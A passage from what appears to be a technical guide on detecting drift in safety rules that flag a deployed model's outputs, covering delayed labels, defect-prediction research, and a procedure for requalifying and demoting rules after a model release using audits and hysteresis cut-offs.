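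*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should respond only to changes that make a model perform worse. It applies confidence sequences to measures such as accuracy, which require labels. A sensible compromise is to let a change in scores trigger an extra audit, but let only the audit change a rule's status.

### When labels arrive late

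A team that waits for real failures instead of having experts judge flags will notice drift later. Researchers have studied this delay in just-in-time defect prediction, which scores each code change by its risk of introducing a bug, as Meta's risk score does. *IRJIT* (2022) explains that a change is labeled early if somebody quickly finds a bug in it. Otherwise, researchers label it clean after a waiting period and may have to reverse that label later. Earlier work that *IRJIT* cites found that ignoring these delays gives false estimates of performance.

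Late labels can also look like drift. The newest flags have had the least time to be confirmed as failures, so a weekly chart of confirmed precision will slope downwards at the end even if true precision hasn't changed. The team can avoid this by comparing flags at the same age, such as 30 days, or by correcting for the delay as described earlier.

Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam (2023), in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, avoid waiting for new labels by looking for changes in how the model arrives at its predictions. Their method has the same weakness as watching scores, since these changes can occur without making the model less accurate.

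There is no standard interval for repeating an audit, because projects drift at different speeds. *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (2023) divides several projects' histories into three-month periods and measures how often one bug-introducing change directly follows another. That rate stayed fairly steady in Mozilla but fluctuated in some other projects.

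### Requalifying rules for a new model

A new release is a predictable source of drift, so a team can prepare for it. The following procedure combines the methods above.

1. Before the release, record the model version with every output and flag, so that the two models' results don't get mixed.
2. Send stored harmless prompts through the new model. If a probe's false positive rate has doubled or halved, reset its threshold.
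3. Run the rules in shadow mode on the new model's outputs, preferably from a small share of real users. Rules against severe harm should keep blocking during this period, with experts judging what they block.
4. Compare the flag rate with the old one and use the odds update to predict each rule's precision. Start the audits with the rules whose flag rates changed most and those that guard against the worst harm.
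5. Audit a fresh random sample of flags from each of those rules, and a sample of unflagged outputs. About 40 flags are enough to distinguish 90% from 75%. If precision differs clearly from the prediction, the base rate isn't the only thing that changed.
6. Enable the rule again, or demote it to a gentler action, such as from blocking to holding for review. Then restart the control chart from the new estimate.

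The team should use different cut-offs to demote a rule and to restore it. Suppose both cut-offs are 80%, a rule's true precision is exactly 80%, and the team audits 50 flags a month. The rule's measured precision would fall below 80% in 42% of months by chance alone. Its status would then change about every other month, and engineers would struggle to keep track of whether it was on.

If the team demotes a rule only when its audited precision is below 70% and restores it at 90% or above, the same rule would change status about once every two years. The gap also delays real changes, so a demoted rule whose true precision had recovered to 85% would wait almost five months on average to be restored. The team can shorten the wait by auditing more flags and moving the two cut-offs closer together. The cut-offs should lie on either side of the precision at which the stronger action becomes worthwhile.

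A demoted rule should keep running, at least in shadow mode, so that the team has new flags to audit.
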